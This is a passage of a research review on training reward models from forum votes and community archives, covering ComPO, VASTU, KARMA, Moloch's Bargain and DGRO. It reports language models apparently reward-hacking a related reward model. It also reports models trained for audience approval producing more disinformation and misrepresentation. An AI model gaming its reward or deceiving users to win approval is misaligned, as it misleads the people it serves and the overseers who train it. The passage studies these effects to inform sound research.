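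Their fine-tuning results also give a rough idea of how much annotation forum votes can replace. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on the votes and then on about 7,000 annotated pairs scored 96.4% on the reasoning part of RewardBench. Without the votes, it scored 88.0% after the same 7,000 pairs and 95.9% after about 800,000 pairs from another dataset. The votes replaced annotation less fully when the model had to predict the choices of Arena users. It scored 64.9% with the votes and 7,000 pairs, and 66.2% with the 800,000 pairs and no votes.

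### Telling the model which community it is writing for

Kumar and colleagues designed their Reddit dataset, ComPRed, to capture disagreement. Its 187 subreddits fall into five groups, and the subreddits in each group discuss similar topics but differ in their values or standards. For example, r/AskHistorians expects detailed answers with sources, while r/History takes similar questions without that rule. More than half of the 1.37 million training pairs come from the group on gender and sexuality.

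ComPO (community preference optimization) puts the subreddit's name in front of the question. The model first learns to imitate preferred answers with the name attached, then trains with DPO on preference pairs in the same format. It learns a separate distribution over answers for each community $c$, $\pi(y \mid x, c)$, instead of a single distribution $\pi(y \mid x)$, so an answer that is likely under one subreddit's name can be unlikely under another's.

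Kumar and colleagues compared this model with one trained with DPO on the same data without subreddit names. They also tested the ComPO model with a wrong name, chosen at random from the same group of subreddits. GPT-4 judged the answers. Given the question and the real subreddit's name, it predicted which answer would get more upvotes there. The table also shows how often separate reward models, trained with and without the name, matched the actual votes.

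| Group | Subreddits | Reward model, no name | Reward model, with name | Right name beats no name | Right name beats wrong name |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 71 | 66.1% | 66.2% | 55.6% | 55.8% |
| Finance | 11 | 65.7% | 66.0% | 56.7% | 52.2% |
| History | 5 | 64.1% | 65.2% | 62.3% | 56.2% |
| Politics | 63 | 63.4% | 64.2% | 59.7% | 58.8% |
| Gender and sexuality | 37 | 63.3% | 64.5% | 55.0% | 54.0% |

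The right forum name improved answers in every group, and it helped more in politics than in science, as one would expect if values differ more than standards of evidence do. Answers with a wrong name were worse than answers with the right one, but generally no worse than answers with no name, so there is little sign that using a related forum's name is worse than pooling. The experiment didn't test names from a different group, which might do more damage.

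The name also did little without the preference pairs. A model that only imitated preferred answers gained almost nothing from it, except in history.

Human raters' preferences broadly matched GPT-4's. Across eight subreddits, the raters preferred the ComPO answer 46.5% of the time and the answer from the model without subreddit names 37.1% of the time, with the rest tied. On r/Conservative, the figures were 50.6% and 27.6%. Human ratings were mixed on the history subreddits, where GPT-4's ratings had shown the largest gain.

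However, these are predictions about votes. Only 58% of the raters used the subreddit they judged even occasionally, and GPT-4 may favour answers that fit a stereotype of a community. When the reward models were tested on real votes, the subreddit's name added at most 1.2 percentage points.

The gain may be small partly because the question often reveals which community it came from. Kumar and colleagues trained a classifier to predict the subreddit from the question alone, and found that ComPO's advantage shrank slightly as the classifier became more confident. The method is also limited outside Reddit, where there is no subreddit name to supply.

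### How well models recognise what a community values

In *VASTU*, Goyal, Zhan and colleagues (2026) used real votes to compare pooled training with separate training for each community. They collected 75,000 comments posted in 2016 and 2017 in 15 subreddits on gaming, science, general questions, advice and politics. A comment counted as valued if its score was above the 95th percentile for its subreddit, and as not valued if it was below the 70th. Leaving out the comments in between makes the task easier than ranking arbitrary comments.

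The measure is AUROC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen valued comment a higher score than a randomly chosen comment from the other group. Random guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect model scores 1.

| Model | One model for all 15 subreddits | A separate model for each |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| XGBoost | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| BERT | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| ModernBERT | 0.73 | 0.74 |

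Logistic regression and XGBoost use measured features of the text, while BERT and ModernBERT are fine-tuned language models. Training a separate model for each subreddit worked better than pooled training in every comparison, even though each separate model was trained on only about a fifteenth of the data. Goyal and colleagues conclude that no single notion of quality fits all communities. That is true of the features they measured, but the gap for the best model is only 0.01, and its scores varied between subreddits with a standard deviation of 0.04. A capable pooled model seems to perform nearly as well as separate ones, possibly because it can use a comment's wording to identify the kind of forum it came from.

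The features that XGBoost used show the differences between communities more clearly. Polite, agreeable and supportive language was the strongest sign of a valued comment in the advice forums, but counted against a comment in gaming, science and politics. Writing about oneself helped in the advice forums but hurt in science and in the question-and-answer forums. A reward model that learned to favor warm language from r/personalfinance would therefore misjudge comments on r/askscience.

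Goyal and colleagues also tested general-purpose models on the same judgement without training them on the votes. GPT-4o scored 0.58 from the comment alone and 0.62 when also given a description of the subreddit and the comment being replied to. A fine-tuned model with only 4 billion parameters scored 0.65 and 0.71 under the same conditions. With simple prompts, the general-purpose models missed more than 80% of the valued comments. They often rejected short, funny or mildly profane remarks as low-effort, and in the gaming forums they rejected inside jokes as irrelevant. The newest model in the comparison was GPT-5-mini, from 2025, so models released since then may do better. But a more capable model still needs information about what a particular forum likes.

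Neither of these experiments trains on the votes of some subreddits and then tests on the votes of others, which would be the most direct check. Other work only comes close. *COPR* (2023) divides the 18 subreddits of SHP into three groups and trains on them in turn, but the reward model that scores the results had already learned from all 18. *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* (2024) learns a reward on r/askvet and checks it on r/askphilosophy, but uses preferences computed from features such as readability, not from votes. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (Le, Cao and colleagues, 2026) used annotated datasets and found that reward models trained on a weaker model's labels could do well on their own dataset but much worse on another dataset for the same quality, such as helpfulness.

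### Why pooling can fail even when everyone votes honestly

Pooling votes can also go wrong without any noise, herding or careless voting. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) studies what happens when people's choices depend on hidden context, meaning something the training data leaves out. Hidden context could be the voter's income, the instructions an annotator received, or the forum where the vote took place. The paper proves that a reward model trained in the standard way then ranks options by Borda count, a rule from voting theory that scores each option by its average win rate against the others.

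Suppose two forums vote on three kinds of answer, and a developer merges the votes without recording where they came from. The first forum supplies 60% of the voters, who all rank the answers x, y, z. The second supplies 40%, who all rank them y, z, x. The merged data then contains these win rates:

- x beats y 60% of the time and z 60% of the time, an average of 0.6.
- y beats x 40% of the time and z 100% of the time, an average of 0.7.
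- z beats x 40% of the time and y never, an average of 0.2.

The pooled reward puts y first, although 60% of the voters prefer x to y. Voting theorists call x the Condorcet winner because it beats each of the others head to head.

The reason lies in how training fits the Bradley-Terry formula. If every pair of options is equally common in the data, the loss is lowest when the reward $r$ satisfies, for each option $a$,

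$$\sum_{c \neq a} \sigma\big(r(a) - r(c)\big) = \sum_{c \neq a} P(a \succ c)$$

The left side adds up the win rates that the reward model predicts for $a$, and the right side adds up the actual ones. Predicted win rates rise with the score, so the option with the highest average win rate must get the highest score. Solving the equations for this example gives y a score 0.3 points above x's and 1.5 above z's.

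| Comparison | Actual share | Share the pooled reward predicts |
|---|---|---|
| x preferred to y | 60% | 42% |
| x preferred to z | 60% | 78% |
| y preferred to z | 100% | 82% |

All three predictions are wrong, and more votes wouldn't improve them, because the formula uses a single scale and no single scale can produce the three actual shares. If the reward model were also given the forum's name, it could learn a separate scale for each forum, with x highest for the first and y highest for the second.

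The result also depends on z, which nobody ranks first. If the developer drops z from the data, x leads y by 0.4 points. If z stays but its pairs are less than half as common as pairs of x and y, x still comes first. Siththaranjan and colleagues assume that all pairs are equally likely, and forum datasets don't meet that assumption. SHP, for instance, excludes low-scoring answers, and a filter like this, meant to remove bad answers, can change which of the good ones comes first.

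The theorem also assumes a fixed list of options and unlimited data. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) points out that elections have separate candidates, while a language model can produce a vast range of related outputs.

Siththaranjan and colleagues found a similar problem in a real preference dataset, Anthropic's HH-RLHF, in which some annotators chose the more helpful response and others the less harmful one. They tested reward models on jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. A reward model trained only on the harmlessness labels preferred the harmful answer for 4% of these prompts, compared with 52% for one trained only on the helpfulness labels. A model trained on both kinds of label, without being told which was which, preferred the harmful answer for 25%.

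However, the researchers had to change the data to create this effect. In the original version, most prompts in the harmlessness half were attempts to elicit bad behaviour, so a pooled model could tell which standard applied. They removed that clue by having GPT-3.5 relabel half of the data by the opposite standard. If posts also reveal which community they come from, that would explain why subreddit names add so little in ComPRed and why one ModernBERT model nearly matches 15 separate ones. Pooling is probably most harmful where two communities ask the same question in the same words and want different answers.

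Developers can check for disagreement between communities without knowing who voted. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models to predict a range of scores for each response instead of a single score. In one version, the text accounted for 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness labels and 77% for the harmlessness labels, but only 53% when the two were combined. A similar drop after merging forums would suggest that their members disagree.

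### Whether the compromise is the better answer

A defender of pooling can reply that y deserves to win because everyone ranks it first or second, while 40% of the voters rank x last. If one chatbot has to give everybody the same answer, an option that nobody strongly dislikes may well be better than a narrow majority's favorite.

Whether the compromise, y, is better than the majority's favorite, x, depends on how strongly people feel, and comparisons don't record that. Suppose 60% of people value x, y and z at 10, 9 and 0, and the other 40% value them at 0, 10 and 5. Then y is worth 9.4 on average and x only 6, so the compromise is clearly better. If the majority's values are instead 10, 1 and 0 and the minority's are 8, 10 and 9, every vote stays the same, but x is worth 9.2 on average and y only 4.6. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can reliably recover these averages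 from comparisons alone, however many it has.

In their example, a chatbot advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from well-off families and would slightly prefer not to read about a grant for low-income students. The few who qualify need the information badly. Each user gets one vote per comparison, so training on the reward model makes the chatbot mention the grant less.

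The case for compromise also assumes that everyone must share one answer. If each forum had its own model, or one model adjusted its answers to the forum, the first forum could get x and the second y, and every member would get their first choice. The case doesn't hold for questions of fact either. If x is the correct dosage of a medicine and y is a popular mistake, y's broad support is no reason to recommend it.

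When a question of values needs a single shared answer, developers can choose a rule for combining votes, such as the bridging used in Community Notes, instead of letting the outcome depend on how often each group's votes happen to appear in the data.

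## A reward model trained on Reddit karma

In *KARMA*, Scott and Roberts (2026) tested what a general chatbot learns from the pooled votes of thousands of communities. They trained a reward model on Reddit karma, the score a comment gets from readers' votes, and then trained six language models to score well on it. They wanted to improve what they call reading the room, the ability to tell whether a joke, sympathy or a plain answer suits a conversation.

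### From karma to a reward

The data came from Pushshift, a public archive of Reddit. After removing explicit content, non-English text and posts with few real replies, Scott and Roberts had about 80,000 posts and 400,000 comments from 14,000 communities. That averages fewer than six posts per community, so the reward model could learn little about any one community's norms.

A comment counts as rewarding if its score is at least 40% of the score of the comment it replies to, so a reply to a 10-point comment needs 4 points. The rule is meant to adjust for the size of a community, because 50 points may be ordinary in a huge forum and exceptional in a small one. But every Reddit comment starts with one point, so the rule, taken literally, marks a reply to a two-point comment as rewarding even if nobody votes on it. Meanwhile, an excellent reply to a 500-point comment fails with 150 points.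 KARMA also has no equivalent of SHP's timing rule, so replies that more people saw have an advantage.

The reward model is a 1-billion-parameter version of Llama, Meta's open model. It takes as input the post, the parent comment, some competing replies and the reply to be scored, and estimates the probability that this reply is rewarding, which is used as the reward. In the main version, Scott and Roberts removed the subreddit's name, the posting time and the author, and formatted each thread like a chatbot conversation.

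The reward model classified 70.8% of the comments held back from training correctly. This accuracy is hard to judge because Scott and Roberts don't report what share of the comments were rewarding. If 60% were, always answering "rewarding" would be right 60% of the time. The model's AUC (called AUROC in *VASTU*) was 0.750, and guessing would give 0.5 whatever the share of rewarding comments.

They then trained the six models with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm, on about 100,000 examples. They trained one version of each model on UltraChat, a curated collection of chatbot conversations, and another on Reddit threads. Both versions wrote their own replies and used the same reward model, so only the conversations they replied to differed. In the tables below, "chat" and "Reddit" refer to these two versions, and "start" refers to the model before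 this training.

### Small gains in social skill

| Model | Humour: start | Chat | Reddit | Toxicity: start | Chat | Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-1B | 0.498 | 0.514 | 0.527 | 0.058 | 0.041 | 0.070 |
| Falcon-7B | 0.512 | 0.528 | 0.535 | 0.068 | 0.038 | 0.078 |
| LLaMA-8B | 0.509 | 0.512 | 0.516 | 0.069 | 0.070 | 0.093 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.489 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.095 | 0.061 | 0.028 |
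| Pythia-1B | 0.500 | 0.501 | 0.501 | 0.071 | 0.053 | 0.037 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.499 | 0.510 | 0.515 | 0.078 | 0.039 | 0.057 |

Humour recognition improved in every case, and Scott and Roberts report that the gains are statistically significant, but they are tiny. The test comes from Annamoradnejad and Zoghi (2020), who collected 200,000 short texts for *ColBERT*, half of them jokes and half news headlines, so guessing gets 50%. The best KARMA model got 53.5%. A naive Bayes classifier, which only counts words, got 87.6% in the *ColBERT* comparison. The jokes also came from Reddit, mostly from r/jokes and r/cleanjokes, so the models may have become slightly better at recognising Reddit's style. And since each text is a single joke or headline without any conversation around it, the test can't measure whether a model can recognise when a joke is welcome.

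The toxicity results are more favorable to karma. Chat training made five of the six models less toxic, and Falcon-7B and Pythia-6.9B improved by more than 40%. Reddit training made the Falcon and LLaMA models more toxic and the Pythia models less toxic. On this test, then, a reward learned from an often hostile website didn't by itself make models hostile.

Chat training also raised scores on a sentiment test for every model except LLaMA-8B. Pythia-1B gained the most, from 0.376 to 0.429. The sycophancy scores are harder to interpret. Falcon-1B's score fell from 0.482 to 0.383 with chat training and to 0.182 with Reddit training, the opposite of what one would expect if training on Reddit threads made models flatter users. LLaMA-8B's score rose slightly with chat training, from 0.998 to 1.011, and then to 1.103 with Reddit training.

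Scott and Roberts also report less stereotyping, using a test that compares the probabilities a model assigns to a stereotyped sentence and to a matching sentence that contradicts the stereotype. They treat lower scores as always better. Pythia-70M's score fell from −0.19 to −2.07 with chat training. If zero means no preference, that model came to strongly favor sentences that contradict the stereotype instead of becoming fair.

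LLaMA-8B did worse than the other models on several of these tests. Scott and Roberts suspect this is because the reward model is also a Llama model, and its mistakes may be easier for a related language model to exploit. They left Llama-1B out of the experiments because they expected this kind of reward hacking from it. The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it comes from one model. Training LLaMA-8B against a reward model from another family would test it.

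### Whether karma works against the truth

Truthfulness got worse. Scott and Roberts measured it with TruthfulQA, 817 questions that Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote to draw out common misconceptions. For example, one question asks what happens if you smash a mirror, and "seven years of bad luck" is a false answer. They measured general knowledge with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. Higher is better on both tests, so a TruthfulQA score of −35 is worse than one of −20.

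| Model | TruthfulQA: start | Chat | Reddit | MMLU: start | Chat | Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-1B | −23.3 | −34.6 | −31.1 | 0.393 | 0.391 | 0.369 |
| Falcon-7B | −21.6 | −35.1 | −38.4 | 0.653 | 0.643 | 0.623 |
| LLaMA-8B | −23.0 | −36.2 | −31.0 | 0.541 | 0.537 | 0.532 |
| Pythia-70M | −17.5 | −19.4 | −5.4 | 0.198 | 0.192 | 0.195 |
| Pythia-1B | −23.2 | −37.4 | −5.4 | 0.233 | 0.229 | 0.229 |
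| Pythia-6.9B | −26.8 | −34.9 | −21.0 | 0.248 | 0.241 | 0.243 |

Scott and Roberts argue that the reward itself caused the loss in accuracy. All six models scored lower on TruthfulQA after chat training, even though the training conversations contained no Reddit text and only the reward came from Reddit. Further training can also make a model forget what it knew, but that should have lowered MMLU scores too, and they fell by at most 0.010. They conclude that writing what people reward across many communities usually means giving up some accuracy.

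It is reasonable to expect this, because voters can't reward accuracy they can't check, as with the insecure code on Stack Overflow. In the model $r = q + b$, a popular falsehood has a high $b$ and a low $q$.

But the Reddit column doesn't fit the argument. All three Pythia models improved on TruthfulQA when trained on Reddit threads with the same reward, which shouldn't have happened if the reward were enough to make a model less truthful. The abstract of *KARMA* says factuality declined "across all conditions". That is true of MMLU, where all 12 trained versions scored lower than their starting points, but only nine of the 12 scored lower on TruthfulQA.

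But their improvement may not be real. After Reddit training, Pythia-70M and Pythia-1B have nearly identical TruthfulQA scores, −5.435 and −5.436, though Pythia-1B is about 14 times the size of Pythia-70M and their scores started almost six points apart. Their scores are also identical on the stereotype test (−0.321) and the sycophancy test (0.003). Perhaps both models collapsed into giving the same kind of empty reply, or perhaps the evaluation had a mistake. Either seems more likely than two such different models becoming far more truthful and reaching almost the same score.

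The scale is a bigger problem, because it affects the declines too. Lin and colleagues score a model by the percentage of its answers that are true or, in a multiple-choice version, by the share of probability it assigns to the true answers rather than the false ones. Neither score can be negative. Scott and Roberts don't explain their scale, but scores like −35 look like logarithms of probabilities. If they reflect only the probability a model assigns to the true answers, a change of style could lower them. A model that has learned to write casually would assign lower probability to all of the formal reference answers, true or false, so its score would fall even if it were no more likely to choose a falsehood.

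If the scores do follow the original method, a model can also get a perfect truthfulness score by not answering any questions, because Lin and colleagues count "No comment" as a truthful answer. They measure informativeness separately for this reason.

*KARMA* also lacks a comparison that would separate the effects of karma from those of training in general. Training the same models on the same chats, but with a reward model built from paid annotators' judgements, would show whether karma does more damage than another reward. MMLU is only a partial substitute for this comparison because guessing gets about 25% on its four-option questions, and the Pythia models started at or below that level, so they had hardly any measurable knowledge to lose.

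In *The Moltbook Files*, Brach, Beltoft and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-14B to imitate posts from Moltbook, a site like Reddit where AI agents write the posts. The model's score on multiple-choice TruthfulQA fell from 36.6% to between 18.7% and 23.1%, depending on how strongly they trained it. When they trained it on the same amount of text from Reddit instead, the score fell to about 21%, so the drop was not specific to machine-written text. Neither experiment used votes or rewards, which shows that a large fall on TruthfulQA doesn't require a karma reward. This can't explain the losses after chat training in *KARMA*, however, because those models weren't trained to imitate social media.

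The consistent fall after chat training is still a reason to suspect that karma and truthfulness conflict, so a developer using karma should measure truthfulness separately. These results don't show how large the conflict is, or that karma is worse than other forms of approval.

### A better predictor and a worse teacher

Scott and Roberts also trained a reward model whose inputs included each comment's subreddit and posting date and time. It predicted karma better, with an AUC of 0.772 instead of 0.750. They then used it to train two of the language models. Lower scores are better in every row below except humour.

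| Model | Test | Start | Reward from text only | Reward from text, subreddit and time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-1B | Humour | 0.498 | 0.514 | 0.491 |
| Falcon-1B | Stereotyping | −0.133 | −0.239 | −0.226 |
| Falcon-1B | Toxicity | 0.058 | 0.041 | 0.100 |
| Falcon-1B | Sycophancy | 0.482 | 0.383 | 0.593 |
| Pythia-1B | Humour | 0.500 | 0.501 | 0.499 |
| Pythia-1B | Stereotyping | −0.200 | −0.431 | −0.300 |
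| Pythia-1B | Toxicity | 0.071 | 0.053 | −0.018 |
| Pythia-1B | Sycophancy | −0.002 | −0.012 | −0.015 |

Falcon-1B became more toxic and more sycophantic with the better predictor than it had been before any training, although it had improved on both with the weaker one. Pythia-1B's results are mixed. One of its toxicity scores is −0.018, while all the other toxicity scores are positive. That is exactly the difference between the other two scores in its row, 0.053 and 0.071, so it may be a change in toxicity entered in the wrong place.

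Scott and Roberts attribute the result to shortcut learning. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as rules that work on standard tests but fail when conditions change. In one of its examples, a network recognises cows on grass but not on a beach, because it relied on the grass. In another, a network seemed to detect pneumonia in X-rays but had partly learned to recognise which hospital took the picture, for instance from a metal marker, and how common pneumonia was there. A test set drawn from the same source as the training data can't expose a shortcut, because the shortcut works there too.

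A subreddit's name could serve the same role as the hospital. Suppose two equally active subreddits supply the data, and 70% of comments count as rewarding in one and 30% in the other. A reward model can then reach 70% accuracy from the name alone. This doesn't help train a chatbot, because all the replies it might give in a conversation share the same subreddit. The reward model has to tell those replies apart, but training puts less pressure on it to learn how when the name already predicts many of the labels.

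The subreddit's name did no such harm in ComPO because each preference pair came from a single subreddit, so the name alone couldn't reveal the winner. KARMA labels comments one at a time, so a model can predict the label directly from the name. Comparing replies within a thread would remove this shortcut, though posting times could still indicate which reply had more readers.

Other research supports the general point that the most accurate reward model isn't always the best one to train with. *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* (2024) reports that moderately accurate reward models produced better language models than the most accurate ones. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove one reason why this can happen. Accuracy depends only on the order in which a reward model ranks responses, but training also needs clear gaps between their scores. If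 the scores of a model's likely responses have a low variance, the reward gives it little direction. The minimum time needed to improve by a given amount grows as

$$\text{Var}(r)^{-1/3}$$

so cutting the variance to a thousandth makes this minimum ten times as long. A perfectly accurate reward model with tiny gaps can be slower to train with than an inaccurate one with large gaps.

A reward model that relied on the subreddit would give similar scores to all replies in a conversation, which could be part of what went wrong. But such small differences in reward should leave a model close to where it started. Falcon-1B moved a long way in the wrong direction, so shortcut learning or some other fault must have made it worse, not just slowed its improvement.

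Scott and Roberts never test directly whether the reward model used a shortcut. They could do so by changing only the subreddit's name and measuring how much the comment's score changes. They also don't say which conversations they used for this training. If they used chatbot conversations, which have no subreddit or posting time, the reward model was judging replies with inputs missing or made up, which could also have distorted its scores. With only two small models and no TruthfulQA results for this comparison, the finding is best taken as a warning against choosing a reward model by its accuracy at predicting karma.

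### Rewarding engagement elsewhere

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested whether models become less honest when they compete for an audience's approval. They asked Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to write sales pitches for real products, campaign messages for real candidates, and social media posts about real news articles. GPT-4o mini simulated the audience by playing 20 people, who compared two messages, wrote down their thoughts and chose one.

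El and Zou trained the models in two ways. In one, a model learned to imitate whichever of its messages the majority preferred. In the other, called text feedback, it also learned to predict the audience's written thoughts. GPT-4o then checked the messages for misconduct. The table shows the results for text feedback. The gain is the trained model's win rate against its untrained version minus 50%, in percentage points. The other figures are the percentage of messages with the problem before and after training.

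| Task | Problem | Qwen: gain | Qwen: before and after | Llama: gain | Llama: before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Misrepresentation | 0.5 | 0.9 → 1.3 | 5.9 | 2.3 → 2.6 |
| Elections | Disinformation | 3.0 | 5.7 → 7.2 | 4.9 | 5.1 → 6.4 |
| Elections | Populism | 3.0 | 26.7 → 29.9 | 4.9 | 23.0 → 25.0 |
| Social media | Disinformation | 7.5 | 1.7 → 4.8 | 2.4 | 7.8 → 5.5 |
| Social media | Encouraging harm | 7.5 | 1.6 → 1.9 | 2.4 | 1.0 → 1.4 |

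Problems became more common in nine of the ten cases, even though the instructions told the models to stay truthful. The exception was on social media, the setting closest to karma, where Llama won more approval while spreading less disinformation. The 188.6% increase in disinformation highlighted in the abstract is Qwen's rise from 1.7% to 4.8% of posts. The abstract also pairs Llama's 4.9% gain in votes with a 22.3% rise in disinformation that came from Qwen under the other training method.

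The results also depend on the simulated audience. When El and Zou described its members by age, income and similar facts instead of by short biographies, populism and misrepresentation still increased, but election disinformation didn't change on average. On social media, disinformation rose in only one of four cases. The trained Llama also persuaded real people, who preferred its product descriptions to the original model's in 520 of 925 comparisons. But a simulated audience can't look anything up, and El and Zou acknowledge that real users might punish invented facts.

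Choosing training text by popularity can also harm a model. In *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025) continued training four models on Twitter posts. Some versions got short posts with more than 500 likes, reposts and replies, and others got long posts with none. On a set of hard science questions, Llama 3 8B scored 57.2% after training on the popular posts and 72.1% after training on the unpopular ones. The posts also differed in length, but Xing and colleagues found that popularity was the better indicator of the harm.

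Meta has used an engagement reward in a real product. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov et al., 2025) describes a model trained to rewrite advertisements so that more people would click on them. In a ten-week randomised trial with about 35,000 advertisers, people clicked on its advertisements in roughly 3.3% of views, compared with roughly 3.1% for a model trained to imitate good advertisements, a relative gain of 6.7%.

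Jiang and colleagues' reward avoids two weaknesses of KARMA's. First, a click rate corrects for unequal exposure. Second, the advertisements in each training pair had the same image, title and target audience, so the reward model could only learn from differences in their text. Jiang and colleagues also tried training a reward model on the click rates of single advertisements, and found it worse at ranking similar texts. KARMA's labels on single comments may have the same drawback. A fairer test of karma would compare replies to the same comment and divide each reply's votes by its views, but only Reddit could supply the view counts.

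## Learning a community's norms from the posts it accepts

A karma reward needs votes, but many communities don't record any. A message board without upvotes still has an archive, which shows the posts that moderators left up and members replied to. Gerard and Volkova's method, density-guided response optimization (DGRO), turns such archives into preference pairs.

### From accepted posts to preference pairs

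DGRO assumes that the replies a community accepts in similar situations resemble one another. If a support group has welcomed hundreds of gentle, personal replies to people in distress, another reply of that kind probably fits its norms and a lecture probably doesn't. The algorithm runs as follows:

1. An encoder, a network that turns text into a list of numbers, gives every accepted reply a position in a space where similar texts lie close together. It does the same for each reply's context, meaning the post or conversation that the reply answered.
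2. Given a new context, the algorithm finds the 150 archived contexts nearest to it and collects the accepted replies to them.
3. It scores each candidate reply by how densely these accepted replies surround it. This score is the candidate's acceptance density.
4. It pairs up candidates for the same context and marks the one with the higher density as preferred.
5. A language model trains on the pairs with DPO, just as it would on pairs that people had labelled.

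The score is a kernel density estimate, a standard way of measuring how crowded a region is. For a candidate at position $x$, with accepted replies at positions $x_j$ and the set of nearest contexts written $B(h)$, it is

$$s(x) = \log \frac{1}{|B(h)|} \sum_{j \in B(h)} \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert x - x_j \rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

An accepted reply adds 1 to the sum if it is at the same point as the candidate, and almost nothing if it is far away. The bandwidth $\sigma$ determines what counts as far, and Gerard and Volkova set it from the typical distance between points.

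This example uses one dimension, though real encoders use hundreds. Positions run from 0 (pure sympathy) to 10 (pure technical information), $\sigma$ is 1, and a support group's four nearest accepted replies lie at 1, 2, 2 and 3.

| Candidate reply | Position | Average of the four terms | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sympathy and a suggestion | 2 | 0.80 | −0.2 |
| Mostly practical advice | 5 | 0.04 | −3.2 |
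| A table of calories | 9 | 4 × 10⁻⁹ | −19.4 |
| A page from a chemistry textbook | 10 | 6 × 10⁻¹² | −25.9 |

DGRO correctly ranks the sympathetic reply above the practical one. But it also ranks the calorie table above the textbook page, although the group has never accepted anything like either. Their scores differ by 6.5 points, more than twice the 3-point gap between the sympathetic and practical replies. DPO uses only the order within each pair, so the meaningless pair gets the same weight as the useful one. Developers could avoid this by discarding pairs in which both candidates have a very low density.

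Gerard and Volkova give a real example of this failure. In an eating-disorder community, someone argued that semaglutide, a weight-loss drug, was not necessarily unsafe when bought from pharmacies that mix it themselves. A member with medical training replied that nobody could guarantee its safety. Of the two machine-written candidates, DGRO ranked a definition of the keto diet above a question about whether the drug was in short supply.

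### How well density predicts votes

Gerard and Volkova tested the idea on SHP. They gave the encoder all the comments in the training data without the labels, then checked how often the preferred comment in a new pair had the higher density. They also tried a global version, which compares each candidate with 1,000 random comments from the subreddit instead of replies from similar threads. They used SteamSHP, a reward model trained on the votes, as the upper benchmark.

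| Subreddit | Test pairs | Global density | Local density | SteamSHP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r/AskHR | 395 | 68% | 71% | 75% |
| r/AskBaking | 1,544 | 53% | 60% | 65% |
| r/AskCulinary | 2,563 | 51% | 57% | 72% |
| r/AskHistorians | 164 | 60% | 72% | 74% |
| r/ChangeMyView | 1,836 | 57% | 61% | 68% |
| r/AskSocialScience | 188 | 59% | 64% | 80% |
| r/AskScienceFiction | 1,987 | 49% | 65% | 72% |

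Local density averaged 64% and SteamSHP 72%. Since guessing gets 50%, density achieved about two thirds of the improvement that SteamSHP got from labels, without using any votes. Global density averaged only 57%, so most of the signal comes from comparing a reply with others written in similar situations.

The method did almost as well as SteamSHP on r/AskHistorians and far worse on r/AskCulinary. The rules of r/AskHistorians require detail and sources, so good answers there share a recognisable form. Two cooking answers may look much alike even though only one of them works, which could explain the difference. The results for the smaller subreddits are less certain than they appear. The paper gives a margin of ±1 point for r/AskSocialScience, but chance variation in 188 pairs would produce a 95% margin of about ±7 points.

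Gerard and Volkova also grouped the pairs by vote ratio and found a rank correlation of 0.48 between a group's ratio and density's accuracy on that group. The correlation was between 0.75 and 0.90 in four subreddits and not statistically significant in the other three. They argue that this rules out a fixed bias, because such a bias would be equally accurate at every level of agreement. But if density simply scored longer replies higher and voters liked length too, density would also be most accurate on pairs with lopsided votes, where the longer comment is more likely to have the other qualities voters like. Local density's advantage over global density is better evidence against a fixed bias, since a fixed bias toward length should help both versions.

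Small communities might be able to use the method because it doesn't need many examples. It reached 95% of its best accuracy with 50 training pairs on r/AskHR, although it needed 1,450 on r/AskHistorians. But this measure is misleading where the best accuracy is low. On r/AskCulinary, 95% of the best accuracy is about 54%, barely better than guessing.

Gerard and Volkova then used DPO to train Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, on pairs they had labelled by density. It recovered much of the accuracy of a model trained on the real votes. Repeating this with Gemma and Llama models of up to 8 billion parameters changed the accuracy by at most 0.6 percentage points.

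### Eating-disorder groups and Russian-language forums

DGRO is meant for communities that have no labelled pairs. Gerard and Volkova worked with clinicians to select data from eating-disorder support communities on Reddit, Twitter and specialised forums. They also used groups on VKontakte, a Russian social network, that collect and discuss reports about a conflict. They judged acceptance by upvotes and long comment threads on Reddit, replies and retweets on Twitter, replies and continuing threads on the forums, and likes and reposts on VKontakte.

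The evaluation compared DGRO with three alternatives: an ordinary instruction-following model, a model with examples of community posts in its prompt, and a model fine-tuned to imitate the community's posts. Three LLM judges (GPT-5-nano, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash) each compared every pair of replies three times. They judged relevance (whether a reply suited the context and the community's norms) and authenticity (whether it sounded like the community). The table shows how often the judges preferred DGRO.

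| Community | Against the ordinary model | Against examples in the prompt | Against fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eating disorders, Reddit | 75.4% | 65.8% | 53.8% |
| Eating disorders, forums | 72.2% | 64.1% | 57.6% |
| Eating disorders, Twitter | 76.1% | 66.3% | 56.9% |
| Conflict, VKontakte | 80.7% | 59.9% | 55.3% |

The comparison with fine-tuning is the most informative, because both models learned from the same posts and only DGRO used density. DGRO's advantage is small. The paper's text reports that DGRO won 58.8% of these comparisons on Reddit, but its results table lists 53.8%, with a margin of 3.1 points. At the lower figure, the two methods are nearly tied.

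One published example shows what the judges may have liked. A member of the Reddit community writes that they are about to binge. The fine-tuned model repeats that it is sorry they feel this way. The DGRO model acknowledges how hard the moment is, mentions the person's progress and suggests pausing to breathe.

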